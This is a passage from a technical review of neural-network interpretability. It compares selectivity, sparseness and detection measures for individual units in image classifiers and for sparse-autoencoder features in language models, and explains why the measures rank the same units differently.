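Monarchs really are rare in AlexNet's task, which is to pick out one class among 1,000, so a response above this threshold is weak evidence of a Monarch on its own. The next layer, however, can combine it with the responses of other units. If three units had these error rates and made independent mistakes, an image that activated all three would be a Monarch about 70% of the time. Real units probably share some of their mistakes, so the network would need more than three, and each layer has thousands.

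A stricter threshold reduces false discoveries but misses most of the butterfly images. For fc6.1199, a threshold that keeps only the top 60 images gives a false-discovery share of 2% and a recall of 5%.

### How the output units score

The low recall at perfect precision looks less bad when compared with that of AlexNet's output units. The training labels make each unit in the output layer, fc8, represent one class. Mean recall at perfect precision in this layer was only about 5%, lower than the 8% of fc7.255. The goldfinch unit, fc8.11, was one of the best, with 8.4%.

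These scores are low even though the network classified every image correctly. AlexNet classifies an image by comparing the output units' responses to that image, whereas recall at perfect precision compares one unit's responses to different images. Suppose a clear photograph of another yellow bird produces a response of 25 in the unit for its own class and 20 in the goldfinch unit, while a blurred goldfinch produces 12 in the goldfinch unit and 8 in the runner-up. The network classifies both images correctly, but the goldfinch unit responds more strongly to the other bird than to the goldfinch.

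AlexNet's last step, the softmax function, turns the 1,000 output values for each image into probabilities that add up to 1. After this step, the goldfinch unit's recall at perfect precision was 95.2%, and the mean for the layer was about 80%. A correctly classified photograph of anything else has a goldfinch probability below 0.5, because its own class has a higher probability.

A recall of 8% at perfect precision is therefore poor evidence that a unit is not a detector. The 2019 paper acknowledges that almost all goldfinch images activate fc8.11 more than most other images do. It describes localist selectivity and recall at perfect precision as too strict or too narrow, and calls for better measures. Maximum informedness partly met that need in 2020, but it was computed only for the hidden layers, so the output units have no score to compare with unit 3290's 0.91.

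### Human ratings of generated images

Researchers also judge units by activation maximization, which searches for artificial images that activate a unit as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues used a version in which a second network generates the images and keeps them fairly realistic. They made 100 images for each unit and arranged them in a panel. Five or six people, from a total of 333, looked at each panel and said whether its images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, which one. A shared colour, shape or texture didn't count.

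| Layer | Panels | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | Names that matched the class of the most activating image | Names that matched the class with the highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| fc8 (output) | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

The last two columns cover only the units with at least 80% "yes" answers. About 11 conv5 units meet that threshold, so the percentages for that layer are rough. Everyone saw dogs in the panel for unit conv5.183. Its most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor".

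The output layer is again a useful benchmark because each of its units has a known class. About 40% of these units failed to reach 80%, and all the participants judged that the toyshop unit's panel contained no common object or place. So a unit can be a class detector even if people can't interpret its panel. If the test missed detectors equally often in every layer, the true shares would still be small, at about 7% in conv5 and 5% in fc6.

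Hidden units whose panels people could interpret generally weren't highly selective either. Most had a recall at perfect precision well below 1%, though the same caution about that measure applies.

### The bus units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

For newer networks, Gale and colleagues tested units already identified as detectors by a different method, which *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced. The method compares the parts of an image where a convolutional unit responds with the parts people have marked as showing a concept, such as a bus. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) applied it to more networks in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*.

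The marked images come from a collection called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, the method sets a threshold that only 0.5% of positions in all the response maps exceed. It enlarges each map to the size of the image and highlights the area above the threshold. The overlap score for a concept is

(area both highlighted and marked) / (area highlighted, marked or both),

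with both areas added up over all the relevant images. This is intersection over union, applied to pixels. The unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept, and counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

That cut-off is low. If the highlighted and marked areas are equal in size, a score of 0.04 means that only 8% of the highlighted area falls on the concept, and a score of 0.17 means that 29% does.

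Still, the labels are not arbitrary. Zhou, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the responses of AlexNet's fifth layer, so each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. Human raters also accepted 71% of the method's labels for that layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

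Gale and colleagues took all the units with an overlap score of at least 0.04 for "bus" in one layer of each of three networks, 49 in total. Two of the networks had learned to classify scenes from a collection called Places365, and one had learned ImageNet's classes. The test used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses. Any of the three counted as a bus. These are the units that they singled out as having the highest overlap scores:

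| Network and training images | Unit | Overlap score | Mean response to buses | Mean response to other images | Precision in the top 100 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 824 | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 20 | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

All 49 units responded more strongly to buses than to other images on average, but the highest precision was 0.58, and the unit with that score had an overlap score of only 0.08. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, eight of the 25 bus units had no buses among their top 100 images. Gale and colleagues conclude that these units are not bus detectors.

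That is hard to dispute for the units with a precision near zero, but for VGG-16's unit 20 it depends on the standard. Buses make up 0.3% of the test images and 53% of the unit's top 100. Some of the other 47 may also contain buses, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label and a picture labelled "traffic light" can also show a bus. The tests also used different photographs, so a unit can pick out buses well in Broden's street scenes and respond even more strongly to an object that is common in ImageNet but rare in Broden.

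In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue for the opposite conclusion with similar numbers. Unit 150 of a VGG-16 trained on scenes has an overlap score of 0.09 for airplanes. On ImageNet photographs, a threshold on this unit's activation separated airliners and warplanes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of images from other classes that fall below the threshold, so 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71.

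Bau and colleagues call unit 150 an airplane detector, but Gale and colleagues reject the label "detector" for fc6.1199, which has an informedness of 0.82. They mostly disagree about what counts as a detector. If unit 150's false-positive and false-negative rates are equal, and two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, then nearly 99% of its detections on ImageNet would be false.

For each scene class, Bau and colleagues also removed the 20 most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the same network. Accuracy at telling that class from the others fell to 53% on average, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. Each class therefore depends on a small group of units, even if no single unit could identify the class alone.

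### How far the conclusion holds

Gale and colleagues conclude that convolutional image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They accept that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, and mention a moderate standard under which a unit should, at some threshold, detect more than half of a class and produce more hits than false alarms. A Monarch unit would meet this standard if, at the threshold where it detects 621 of the 1,241 butterflies, it also detected fewer than 621 other images, a false-positive rate below 0.09%.

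The published scores don't directly test this moderate standard. Maximum informedness sets a low threshold that lets in many false alarms, recall at perfect or 95% precision sets a very high one, and the standard falls between them. Unit fc6.1199 probably wouldn't pass, because its responses to Monarchs and to other images overlap widely, but a full precision-recall curve would show whether it does.

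Using only correctly classified images probably made the units look more selective. It removed about 45% of the photographs, including any that AlexNet misclassified as Monarchs, which are likely to activate Monarch units strongly. It also raised the proportion of Monarchs from about 1 in 1,000 images to 1 in 581, because AlexNet classifies them unusually well. Both effects would raise measured selectivity, so this choice does not weaken the negative conclusion.

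Sampling matters more for the claim that AlexNet has no localist units. The researchers left out 45% of fc7 and a third of fc6, so they had a 45% chance of missing a single localist unit in fc7. If there were many such units, they would have been very unlikely to miss them all.

The most serious limit is that the scores rely on ImageNet's class labels, which may not match what a unit detects. A unit that responds to orange and black wings, or to any butterfly, would have many false alarms as a Monarch detector but might have almost none as a detector of its own feature. ImageNet has six butterfly classes. If they were equally common, a unit that detected every butterfly and nothing else would give five-sixths of its responses to butterflies other than Monarchs, yet its informedness for Monarchs would still be about 0.995. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in balanced accuracy,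 which fell for only 54% of units when they made a matching concept too broad. The study's low precision and high informedness are compatible with a unit that detects something broader than its class, or with one that detects nothing nameable.

AlexNet dates from 2012, and VGG-16 and GoogLeNet from 2014. The study tested the two newer networks on buses only, so it is weak evidence about image classifiers in general and no evidence about language models. But selectivity measures disagree outside AlexNet too. *Selective Is Selective, or Not* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four measures of face selectivity in a VGG-16 trained to recognize both faces and objects. When each position of a channel was scored separately, up to 20% of units counted as face-selective by a simple index based on the ratio of responses, compared with at most 3% by the other three measures. When the positions were combined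 into one score per channel, d-prime identified the most face-selective channels, up to 35%.

They also ranked the channels by how much removing each one harmed face recognition. The ratio index matched this ranking best, but the correlation was only 0.29 in magnitude. Yet a simple classifier identified individual faces about equally well from equal-sized sets of channels chosen by each measure. The choice of measure therefore affected which channels looked selective much more than how well the chosen channels could identify a face.

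Martin, who co-wrote the AlexNet study, tested many more models in the thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021) and found that common measures often bunch units near the bottom or top of their range. The class for which a unit mattered most was rarely the class for which it was most selective. Gale and colleagues had suggested that AlexNet lacks localist units because it does not have to hold several items at once. Martin tested this idea and found that increasing the pressure on networks to hold several items at once did not produce more highly selective units.

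Unit fc6.1199 would probably pass a more recent test. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked, and asks it whether a single visual feature explains them all. At least 19 of the top 20 images for fc6.1199 are Monarchs, though the unit misses many other Monarch images.

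## Why the measures rank the same units differently

In the AlexNet results, the measures rank the same units differently. Those units differ from each other in many ways at once, so the causes are hard to separate. The five test units are simple enough that each difference in score can be traced to a difference in their responses.

### The scores side by side

Each cell gives a unit's score, followed by its rank among the five. An equals sign marks a tie.

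| Measure | One-image | Whole-class | Raised-baseline | Two-class | Partial-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1.0 (1=) | 1.0 (1=) | 0.05 (5) | 0.80 (3) | 0.57 (4) |
| Excess kurtosis | 995 (1) | 5.1 (2=) | 5.1 (2=) | 0.25 (4) | 0.24 (5) |
| Hoyer | 1.0 (1) | 0.71 (2) | 0.001 (5) | 0.57 (3) | 0.44 (4) |
| Gini | 0.999 (1) | 0.90 (2) | 0.01 (5) | 0.80 (3) | 0.68 (4) |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.003 (5) | 0.47 (2=) | 0.47 (2=) | 0.72 (1) | 0.25 (4) |
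| Top-60 precision | 0.11 (5) | 1 (1=) | 1 (1=) | 0.5 (4) | 1 (1=) |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0.01 (4) | 1 (1=) | 1 (1=) | 0 (5) | 0.6 (3) |
| Maximum informedness | 0.01 (5) | 1 (1=) | 1 (1=) | 0.89 (3) | 0.6 (4) |
| AUPRC | 0.11 (5) | 1 (1=) | 1 (1=) | 0.50 (4) | 0.64 (3) |

The activity fraction and the Vinje-Gallant score rank the units exactly as Hoyer does. AUROC and d-prime rank them as maximum informedness does.

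The one-image unit ranks first or joint first on the class selectivity index, kurtosis, Hoyer and Gini, but last on top-60 precision. The raised-baseline unit has perfect precision but ranks last on the class selectivity index, Hoyer and Gini. The two-class unit ranks first on mutual information but has the lowest recall at perfect precision, and the partial-class unit ties for first on top-60 precision but ranks last on kurtosis. The whole-class unit is the only one that ranks first or second on every measure.

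Across the five units, Gini and maximum informedness have a rank correlation of −0.46, so they tend to rank the units in opposite orders. Because these units are deliberately extreme, they show how much the measures can disagree but not how often. In AlexNet, the measures agreed weakly, with no such reversal.

### Five changes to one unit

To separate the causes, each row of the next table makes one change to the original partial-class unit. The original unit has an activation of 1 on 60 of the 100 images in class A, 0.5 on 300 images from other classes, and 0 on the remaining 640 images.

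| Change | Index | Excess kurtosis | Hoyer | Gini | Top-60 precision | Recall at perfect precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Silence a random half of its responses | 0.57 | 4.2 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Add 1 to every response | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise the weaker responses from 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.29 | −1.7 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
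| Respond with 1 to the 40 missed images of class A | 0.71 | −0.22 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 90 classes that produce no response | 0.95 | 39 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Hoyer and Gini move in every row, and top-60 precision moves in only one.

### Zeros, and where they fall

Silencing a random half of the unit's responses makes it a worse detector but raises all three sparseness scores, because zeros raise these scores regardless of which inputs produce them. The selectivity index stays at 0.57 because both class means halve. Top-60 precision drops to 0.5 because only 30 full responses remain, and weaker responses to other classes take the other 30 places.

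Sparseness scores rise at different rates as the share of zeros grows. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures on rows of zeros and ones with a gradually increasing share of zeros. Kurtosis barely rose until the rows were almost empty, then rose sharply. For an on/off unit, Gini rises linearly with the share of zeros. If the unit goes from responding to 10% of inputs to responding to 0.1%, its Gini rises from 0.90 to 0.999 and its excess kurtosis from 5 to 995. A layer's average kurtosis can therefore depend mostly on the few units that respond most rarely, even though those units hardly affect its average Gini.

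The share of the class that the unit responds to has almost the opposite effect. When the partial-class unit also responds to the 40 images it missed, its recall and informedness reach 1, and kurtosis, Hoyer and Gini all fall. Top-60 precision was already at its maximum. The index rises from 0.57 to 0.71, but only because the unit responds to some images outside class A. For a unit that never responds outside its class, the index is 1 however many class members it misses.

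These two properties explain the one-image unit's ranks. The unit does not respond to the other 99 images in its class, which makes it sparser and reduces its recall to almost zero but leaves its index at 1.

### Baselines

Adding 1 to every response lowers the index to 0.16, Hoyer to 0.03 and Gini to 0.12, but does not change kurtosis or the detection measures. Apart from scale, this added constant is the only difference between the raised-baseline unit and the whole-class unit.

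Correlation and cosine similarity can also disagree, although their formulas differ only in that correlation subtracts the means first. Oikarinen and colleagues found that both passed their tests for scoring neuron explanations, but they warn that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Compared with the labels for class A, the whole-class unit scores 1 on both measures. The raised-baseline unit also has a correlation of 1, but its cosine similarity is 0.35, barely above the 0.32 of a unit that responds identically to every image.

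A baseline can also affect which units a researcher looks at. To estimate how many neurons respond to several concepts, Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation for each concept and measured how much the lists overlapped. For four parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was about 38% in the original model and 18% in a sparse autoencoder. A neuron with a high constant baseline appears on every list, regardless of which concepts it distinguishes, so some of the 38% may come from baselines. Their Jensen-Shannon score, which compares whole distributions, does not have this problem.

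### How much of the tail a measure examines

Raising the 300 weaker responses from 0.5 to 0.99 makes them almost as strong as the full responses to class A. The index halves and kurtosis falls to −1.7, but precision, recall and informedness stay the same, because the 60 strongest responses still all belong to class A. In a real network, slight variation between images would probably mix the two groups, but the detection measures don't reflect that risk in this idealized row.

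Increasing k, which examines more of the tail, can reverse the precision ranking of the same two units. At k = 60, the partial-class unit has a precision of 1 and the two-class unit has 0.5. At k = 200, the partial-class unit drops to 0.3 while the two-class unit stays at 0.5.

Random samples can miss the inputs that a rarely active unit responds to. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe an autoencoder feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither, so it usually can't test a description of the feature. A sample of the strongest responses would contain many mentions, but if one topic produced slightly stronger responses, the feature could appear to have a single meaning.

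### The number of inputs and classes

Adding 90 classes that produce no response raises the index from 0.57 to 0.95, Gini from 0.68 to 0.97 and kurtosis from 0.24 to 39. The detection measures do not change. The two-class unit's informedness would rise, because the new classes would lower its false-positive rate, but adding classes cannot make up for the images that the partial-class unit misses.

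If the new classes activated the unit, precision would fall and recall at perfect precision could drop sharply. The direction of the change therefore depends on both the measure and which classes the researcher adds.

Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar effect of rarity in simulated neurons. When a concept covered more than 10% of the inputs, making it too broad clearly lowered every score except precision, the share of a neuron's strong responses that belong to the concept, which they call "recall". As concepts became rarer, the drop in accuracy and AUROC gradually disappeared. Accuracy and Spearman's rank correlation performed poorly whether the concept was too broad or too narrow, because both depend largely on inputs that neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron.

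The number of images per class also affects the scores. As earlier examples showed, more images lower the index of a random unit and make recall at perfect precision harder to achieve. Some sparseness formulas also change with sample size. When Hurley and Rickard drew larger and larger samples from one Poisson distribution, only Gini, Hoyer and their uncentred kurtosis converged, the kurtosis only by shrinking towards zero.

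### Networks trained to raise the index

If this account is right, the index and precision should disagree when units do not respond to some images of their own class. Leavitt and Morcos compared the two measures in networks they had trained to have a higher or lower index. They set k to the number of test images per class (1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for Tiny ImageNet), the largest k at which a perfect detector can still score 1.

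Training networks to lower the index also lowered precision. Training to raise the index raised precision in an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet and, under moderate pressure, in a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. Under stronger pressure, the two measures were less consistently related in the CIFAR-10 network.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that very sparse activity is a good way to maximize the index but not precision. In their example, a unit responds to ten images of cats and to nothing else. Its index is 1, but its precision is 0.11 because precision is calculated over the 1,000 top-ranked images. The ten cats rank first, and the other 990 are images that don't activate the unit. About a tenth of those are cats by chance, which brings the total to roughly 108 cats. With k = 10, the unit's precision would be 1.

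The training method makes this outcome plausible. Once a unit is silent outside its class, its index is already 1, so the part of the loss that rewards selectivity does not penalize it if it stops responding to most of the class.

Leavitt and Morcos's counts of active units partly support the explanation. They called a unit sparse if it failed to respond to at least half of the images. In the Tiny ImageNet network, where the measures kept moving together, sparse units made up more than 10% of units only when the constant that sets the pressure reached 10. In the CIFAR-10 network, where the measures diverged, sparse units became more common. But with the constant at 0.7, most units in that network still responded to over 80% of the images, so sparseness could explain a disagreement only under stronger pressure or in a minority of units.

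Dead units became more common in the CIFAR-10 network roughly in proportion to the pressure, and excluding them made the effect of training on the index more regular. A dead unit has an index of 0 and a precision near the chance level of 0.1, so it lowers both averages and would not by itself make them diverge.

The comparison also uses averages over units, and the measures' averages can rise together even if the measures rank individual units differently. Plotting each unit's index against its precision, with its share of zero responses marked, would test the explanation more directly.

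### Face-selective units in VGG-16

Lado and Dobs compared the measures on the same network and images, and found that the one that classified the most units as face-selective depended on how the channels were scored. It was the ratio-based contrast index when they scored each position in a channel separately (up to 20%, against at most 3% for the other measures), and d-prime when they gave each channel one combined score (up to 35%).

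The share of zeros and the baseline could explain this reversal, although Lado and Dobs did not test them as causes. Suppose a single position outputs 1 for 2% of faces and 1% of other images, and 0 for the rest. Its mean response to faces is twice its mean response to other images, so its index is 0.33, which passes their cut-off of 0.3. Its d-prime is 0.08, far below their cut-off of 0.65, because the two sets of responses are nearly identical.

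Combining many positions turns rare responses into a steadier signal with a higher baseline. For example, a channel might have a mean response of 1.2 to faces and 1.0 to other images, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its index of 0.09 would fail the threshold for selectivity, while its d-prime of 1 would pass. Averaging across positions gave fewer selective channels than taking the maximum or the Euclidean length, as one would expect if a face activates only part of the map.

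The choice of measure also affects conclusions about the network as a whole. Only the contrast index showed a clear increase in face selectivity towards the deeper layers, so a study that used only the other measures would not report that selectivity builds up through the network.

Lado and Dobs computed rank correlations between the measures in each layer of a network, before and after training. From the seventh convolutional layer on, agreement between the measures was higher after training, and it increased with depth only in the trained network. This may be because an untrained network has few units with a strong preference for faces, so the order depends on small differences, which the formulas treat differently.

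The classifier described earlier recognized faces about equally well whichever measure was used to choose its 96 channels from the last convolutional layer. This suggests that any of the measures can find a useful set of channels, but it is weak evidence that they agree, because different sets of 96 channels can carry much the same information about identity. A comparison with 96 channels chosen at random would show how much the selection contributed.

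### Rank and cut-off

Two measures that rank units identically can still give different counts of sparse units. For example, Hoyer and the Vinje-Gallant score always produce the same ranking on a fixed stimulus set, but with a cut-off of 0.5, the partial-class unit is sparse by the Vinje-Gallant score (0.67) and not by Hoyer (0.44). Reporting only the number of sparse units would make the two measures appear to disagree.

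The percentages from Lado and Dobs mix both kinds of disagreement. The measures' cut-offs have no common scale. The contrast index had to exceed 0.3, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.86 between the mean responses. The Wilcoxon test, which compares the ranks of the responses, had to give a p-value below 0.001. The fourth measure required a significant t-test against every other category.

Cut-offs based on statistical significance also depend on the number of images. In an ordinary t-test at the 0.001 level, a d-prime of 0.65 is just large enough to be significant with about 50 images in each group, while 0.33 is enough with 200. More units would count as selective in the larger test even if their responses followed the same distributions.

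Often the scores have no natural cut-off. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) used three scores of semantic coherence for features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. One compares spelling, one uses cosine similarity, and the third is an entropy over a top 100. The scores correlated only moderately. Each had a continuous distribution, generally with a single peak, so there was no gap between coherent features and the rest, and the researchers selected features by percentile instead.

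Percentile cutoffs make measures easier to compare, because each measure selects the same number of features and the selected sets can differ only in how the measures rank them. However, these cutoffs cannot show how many features are coherent, since a top-10% rule selects 10% of a layer's features even if all of them are meaningless.

### Language neurons and negative responses

The baseline can affect a search for selective neurons, as work on multilingual language models shows. One common score is the entropy of how often a neuron is active in each language, where "active" means that its response is above zero. Low entropy means that the neuron is active mostly in a few languages.

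If the ten classes were languages, the one-image and whole-class units would both have an entropy of 0 bits. The two-class unit would have 1 bit, the partial-class unit 3.29 bits and the raised-baseline unit 3.32 bits, the maximum. Entropy would therefore rank the units in the same order as the class selectivity index, including the tie. A later version of the score also ranks a neuron higher if it is often active in its best language, which would put the whole-class unit ahead of the one-image unit.

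*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares whole distributions instead of using the count. For each pair of languages, the method measures the overlapping area of the neuron's two response distributions. It selects the neuron if the distributions for one group of languages overlap very little with those for all the other languages. The raised-baseline unit would easily meet this criterion, since its responses to class A never overlap with its responses to anything else.

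In Llama-3.1-8B, this method found English neurons whose distinctive responses are negative. These neurons look silent if only positive responses are counted. The researchers also tried other ways of comparing the distributions, and found that whether a formula took the scale of the responses into account mattered much more than its exact form. Three formulas that ignore scale, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence, selected nearly the same neurons, while two that depend on scale gave different sets.

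The two entropy scores selected 4,587 and 1,814 neurons for single languages, and the new method selected 2,972. Because these totals depend on the cut-offs, the researchers also repeated their comparison with equal numbers of neurons.

About 93% of the neurons that the new method associated with Chinese were also associated with at least one other language, most often Japanese. A score that measures selectivity for one language at a time will rank such neurons low, just as recall at perfect precision ranks the two-class unit last.

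### Agreement among sparse autoencoder scores

Some measures agree. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked the features of an autoencoder for Gemma-3-4B-Instruct by Cohen's d, by AUROC and by the ratio of how often they were active in two groups of inputs. The three lists of the top 100 features overlapped substantially. This fits the account above, because many of the causes of disagreement were absent. All three measures used the same inputs and labels, and autoencoder features are usually zero when inactive, so no baseline activity distorts the scores.

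Although the three measures agreed, most of the features they selected responded to particular tokens or short phrases, and the researchers found no genuine reasoning feature with any of the measures. Errors in the labels affect every measure that uses them.

The same two measures can agree in one autoencoder and not in another. Filus and Pokuciński compared their score, which counts the active features that two images share, with one based on the similarity of the images' embeddings (the vectors a pretrained model assigns to them). Across 54 autoencoders for three image models, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.93.

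Much of the variation in the correlation between the two scores has been attributed to the embeddings. In CLIP, a model trained on images and text, the embeddings of two random images have a cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.07 in DINOv3, a model trained only on images. But the embeddings can't explain all of the variation, because one type of autoencoder trained on the same CLIP embeddings gave correlations of 0.22 to 0.35 with ten active features per image and 0.87 to 0.90 with 64. With only ten active features, adding or removing one shared feature changes the overlap between two images considerably, so the score based on that overlap may be noisier. The autoencoders with ten active features also preserved less information about the images, which could have affected either score.

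Agreement between measures also depends on how much the things being ranked differ. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined the measures in SAEBench, a set of tests that score whole autoencoders. The mean rank correlation between measures was 0.44 across autoencoders with different architectures, but only 0.08 across variants of a single design. Individual correlations are rough, because one of the study's panels contained only four autoencoders, but the drop in the average is large. Similarly, measures that agree on which units are selective in a whole network may agree little on the order of the top 50.

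A score for a whole autoencoder also depends on how its features are weighted. Most evaluations weight them equally, but Zhang and Wang object that a few features contribute a disproportionate share of the activation. In the autoencoders they tested, which had 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation for an input. The features that contributed most were also less interpretable than the others. An autoencoder can therefore score lower when features are weighted by their share of the activation than when they are weighted equally, even though the individual feature scores are the same.
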